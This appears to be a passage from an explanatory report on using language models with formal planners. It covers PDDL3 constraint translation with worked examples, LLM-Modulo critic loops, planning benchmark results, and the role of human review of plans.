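Checking every action is not practical either. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) usually dealt with an error by going back through the agent's history from the beginning. They wanted some checkpoints, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". They were content with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate. Checkpoints can catch a departure that nobody could have foreseen from the original plan, if people still read what they are approving. One developer told Felder and colleagues that repeated confirmation requests had led to a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter" instead of discussing the plan.

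## Language models that pass a user's wishes to a formal planner

An automated planner can check whether the steps of a plan are compatible, if someone supplies the rules. Some researchers therefore use a language model only to turn the user's words into formal constraints, and have a planner make the plan. TRAINS-95 also turned spoken requests into constraints, but its grammar and vocabulary were built around train routes, while a language model can accept almost any wording.

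### From a typed sentence to a simulated flight

In *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, Favier, La and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a system of this kind from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is meant for people such as first responders, who know their work but not formal planning languages. They may need a workable plan within minutes, while computing the best one could take hours.

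The screen in the demonstration shows planes that carry people between cities. The work goes as follows:

1. The user reads a description of the problem and types a constraint in ordinary language.
2. A language model rephrases it, divides it into simpler and more explicit constraints, and briefly explains its choices. The user can correct these in words.
3. A language model encodes each explicit constraint in PDDL3, a formal planning language, and a program checks the syntax.
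4. A different language model translates the code back into ordinary language, so that the user can compare it with the original wish.
5. An automated planner looks for a plan that obeys every active constraint.
6. A simulator animates the plan. The user can then add or delete constraints, or switch them on and off, and run the planner again.

The user never has to read PDDL3. Favier and colleagues use a different model for the fourth step to reduce the risk of bias in the back-translation.

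### One sentence in PDDL3

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard way to write domain models and planning problems. Its third version, PDDL3, lets people constrain the whole course of a plan as well as its end. Gerevini and Long designed PDDL3 to express both hard constraints and preferences (*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, 2006), but the MIT system uses only the hard constraints.

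In an invented example, plane 1 starts in Rome and the user types "Plane 1 should go to Delhi via Cairo". The language model could split this request into two constraints.

| Explicit constraint | PDDL3 |
|---|---|
| Plane 1 is in Delhi at some point | `(sometime (at plane1 delhi))` |
| Plane 1 is in Cairo before it is in Delhi | `(sometime-before (at plane1 delhi) (at plane1 cairo))` |

In this notation the operator comes first, followed by the facts it applies to. The fact `(at plane1 delhi)` is true or false in each state of the plan. There is one state before the first action and another after each action, so a plan with n actions has states s₀ to sₙ. The two operators then mean:

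- `(sometime p)`: p is true in at least one state.
- `(sometime-before p q)`: for every state sᵢ in which p is true, there is an earlier state sⱼ, with j < i, in which q is true.

The second constraint alone does not require the plane to fly, because a plane that stays in Rome satisfies it. Even together, the two constraints are looser than "via" may suggest, since they allow a flight from Rome to Cairo, then Madrid, then Delhi. A user who wanted the plane to fly directly from Cairo to Delhi would have to say so.

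### The right cities in the wrong order

`sometime-before` takes its arguments in the reverse of English order, so "Cairo before Delhi" is written with Delhi first. A language model could plausibly follow the English order and write `(sometime-before (at plane1 cairo) (at plane1 delhi))`, which means that the plane may visit Cairo only after it has been in Delhi.

| Route | With the correct constraints | With the cities swapped |
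|---|---|---|
| Rome, Cairo, Delhi | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Rome, Delhi | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Rome, Delhi, Cairo | Forbidden | Allowed |

The swapped version is valid PDDL3, so it passes the syntax check. The planner then produces a plan, probably a direct flight to Delhi, that is guaranteed to obey the wrong rule. The user might notice the mistake in the back-translation, which should read something like "Plane 1 may visit Cairo only after Delhi". A user who misses it there may still see it in the animation, which shows the plane flying past Cairo.

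The animation is a weaker check than the back-translation because it shows only one plan. If the language model left out the order and required only that the plane visit both cities, the planner might still produce a plan that visits Cairo first, and the animation would look right. The error could appear much later, when some other change led the planner to put Cairo second. The back-translation describes the rule itself, but the user has to read it carefully, and participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment often trusted faulty plans that read well.

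### When two wishes conflict

Suppose the translation is correct and the user later adds "Keep plane 1 out of Cairo", which becomes `(always (not (at plane1 cairo)))`. The plane must now reach Delhi, pass through Cairo before that, and never enter Cairo. Any two of these constraints can hold together, but not all three, so they form a minimal nogood like those MAPGEN could calculate. A language model could describe such a short list to the user.

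Cocoa's plans are lists of sentences, so they do not allow such a proof. Favier and colleagues do not describe explanations of this kind, but their users can switch constraints off one at a time to find the conflict.

The explanation also depends on the translation. If the translation swapped the cities, the three constraints would no longer conflict, so the planner would return the direct flight and the user would not learn that the two requests were incompatible.

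### How often is the translation right?

Favier and colleagues do not report how often their system translates correctly or how often users catch its mistakes. The closest figures from the same laboratory are older and measure how much users' advice helps. In the experiment in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-Level Strategies* (Kim, Banks and Shah, 2017), people described strategies for solving a problem, and the planner received these as preferences. Robohub's *researchers add a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms* gives the average improvement in the plans.

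| | Flight planning | Satellite positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with numerical quantities | 13% | 16% |
| Problems with time | 12% | 10% |

The gains were statistically significant and required little extra computing time. However, the translation still needed human help, so the figures don't measure a language model's accuracy. A planner can ignore a preference that would make the plan worse, but it must satisfy the newer system's hard constraints. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that a poor suggestion can therefore make the problem harder or even unsolvable.

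Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six language models from 2025 to translate 90 plain-language goals into PDDL. Colleagues who had never used PDDL wrote most of these. The domain models could express only half of the goals, and for the rest the correct response was to say that the goal could not be expressed. The language models responded correctly in 92% to 96% of cases.

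The language models' most worrying mistake was to write a formal goal for a wish that the domain model could not express. Each language model did this for two to four of the 45 such wishes. The planner would then plan for something the user had not asked for, with no error message to warn the user. The language models made many more of these mistakes before the researchers added examples to the instructions showing why a goal might be impossible to express.

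Language models seem to find rules about what happens during a plan harder to handle than goals, which describe only how the plan should end. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after", to standard planning problems. This often halved the share of correct plans. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested, did about 30% worse.

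PDDL3 has special notation for constraints, but the models did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL. They made more syntax errors, probably because their training data contained little PDDL3. When they could revise their code after an error message, most of the remaining errors were semantic.

This test was harder than the MIT system's task because the models also had to write the domain model and the problem, so its results do not give an error rate for that system. They suggest, however, that the back-translation matters more than the syntax check, which cannot detect mistakes of meaning.

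The rule about the two blocks also shows a limit of PDDL3, whose constraints apply to states, not actions. Favier and colleagues say that their system cannot encode a wish if the domain model lacks the necessary facts. The system might therefore be unable to express an MIT user's wish for a plane to refuel immediately after landing. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) uses a mixture of PDDL and Python for robot tasks, where users may want to fix the order of actions or forbid some of them.

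### LLM-Modulo: the language model proposes and the checkers decide

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks language models should do more than translate a user's wishes for a formal planner. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that the model suggest whole plans and that external programs, called critics, accept or reject them.

Hard critics check whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and whether the plan respects its time limits and resources. A program called VAL can do this for plans written in PDDL. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A critic that finds a problem can just reject the plan, list one or all of the faults, or suggest a repair. Another component combines this feedback into a new prompt, and the language model tries again. The system returns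 a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it.

Suppose the model proposes flying plane 1 from Rome to Delhi, but the plane has only enough fuel to reach Cairo. The fuel critic reports that the flight is too long. The model might then add a stop in Cairo, and the critics would check the new plan from the beginning.

The loop guarantees that any plan it returns is correct according to its hard critics. But like TRIPS, it can fail to find a plan when one exists, because the language model may never generate it.

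People have a smaller part in this loop than in most mixed-initiative systems. Experts help build the model of the domain once, and users help specify each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues leave people out of the cycle of proposals and objections because repeated prompting takes too much time. They also warn that a person can unknowingly steer the language model to the right answer and then credit the language model with finding it.

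This is sensible for errors that a program can detect. But users often discover what they want only when they see a concrete plan, as the TRAINS-95 researchers argued, so they would still need to review the accepted plan and state any new wishes. The loop can also start from a plan that somebody else supplies, so a user could edit an accepted plan and send it back to the critics.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics that check plans in their system to NASA mission planning, where people and programs each approve a plan from their own point of view. When JPL tried using Claude to plan a Mars rover's route, a simulation and human drivers similarly checked the route it proposed.

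### Can language models plan now?

The evidence for the proposal came from tests of models from 2023 and 2024. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the best model solved 59% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, no model solved more than about 4%.

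Adding VAL as a critic raised the share of problems solved to 82% in Blocksworld, with up to 15 rounds of feedback, and to 70% in a logistics test. The share reached only about 10% when names were disguised, because the model seldom proposed a plan worth correcting. On a travel-planning test, critics improved results about sixfold, from the 0.7% that the best earlier method achieved with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 4%.

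Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of the same kind, including Blocksworld. Many were much harder than the older ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld instead of five. The table compares four language models with Scorpion Maidu, the conventional planner that solved the most problems.

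| | All problems, normal names (of 360) | All problems, random names (of 360) | Rover problems, normal names (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 16 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 31 |

The claim that LLMs can't plan is therefore out of date. Training aimed at planning can also help smaller or older models. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues at MIT (2025) taught models to reason explicitly about whether each action was possible, and they report accuracy of up to 94%, a gain of 66 percentage points.

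An external checker is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to separate its valid plans from the rest. Without a checker, a user would have to find the invalid plans by reading them. Language models also used far more energy than the conventional planners, which typically solved a problem within seconds on one processor core. Where a formal model already exists, letting a planner do the search usually takes less energy.

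### Who writes the domain model?

In both designs, somebody has to describe the domain formally or write the checkers. The effort is reasonable when the rules are stable and many plans use them. In the game testing that Balyo and colleagues have in mind, one domain model can serve hundreds of tests, and software can read the starting situation from the game. An expert has to revise the model only when the game changes significantly.

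Most office and research work lacks this advantage. A planner needs the effects of each action in advance, and research is often meant to discover those effects. In the plan about green roofs from the Cocoa section, a formal model could record that the search for papers must come before the summary, but not what "explain why the results differ" will produce, because nobody knows the explanation yet.

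Language models can reduce the work of building a formal model by writing part of it. According to MIT AeroAstro, users of LLMFP, another MIT system, give it a description of the problem, some background and a question, and the language model turns these into a problem for a solver. In the travel-planning test, Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model list the kinds of critic they needed, with light human supervision, and write several of them.

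But if a language model writes the rules and the user cannot read them, the guarantee covers only the rules the model wrote. Balyo and colleagues still consider experts necessary for domain models. A missing rule is especially hard to notice because the planner never rejects a plan for breaking it. If the model left out the rule that a loading bay closes at noon, the dispatcher's planner could still send the van there in the afternoon.

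Programmers also have no planner for their work, but they are better off. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that automated programming already follows the LLM-Modulo pattern, since a language model proposes code and other software checks it. Compilers and tests do not need a description of every action a programmer might take. But they check the code rather than the plan, so they may reveal a conflict between two steps only after the agent has carried out both.

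For some tasks, a formal model of only part of the problem is enough. A trip's price and flight departure times are easy to check formally, but whether a day in Rome will be relaxing is not. An office agent could likewise have a program check dates, budgets and meeting clashes and leave the rest to the user, as long as the screen showed which parts of the plan the program had checked.
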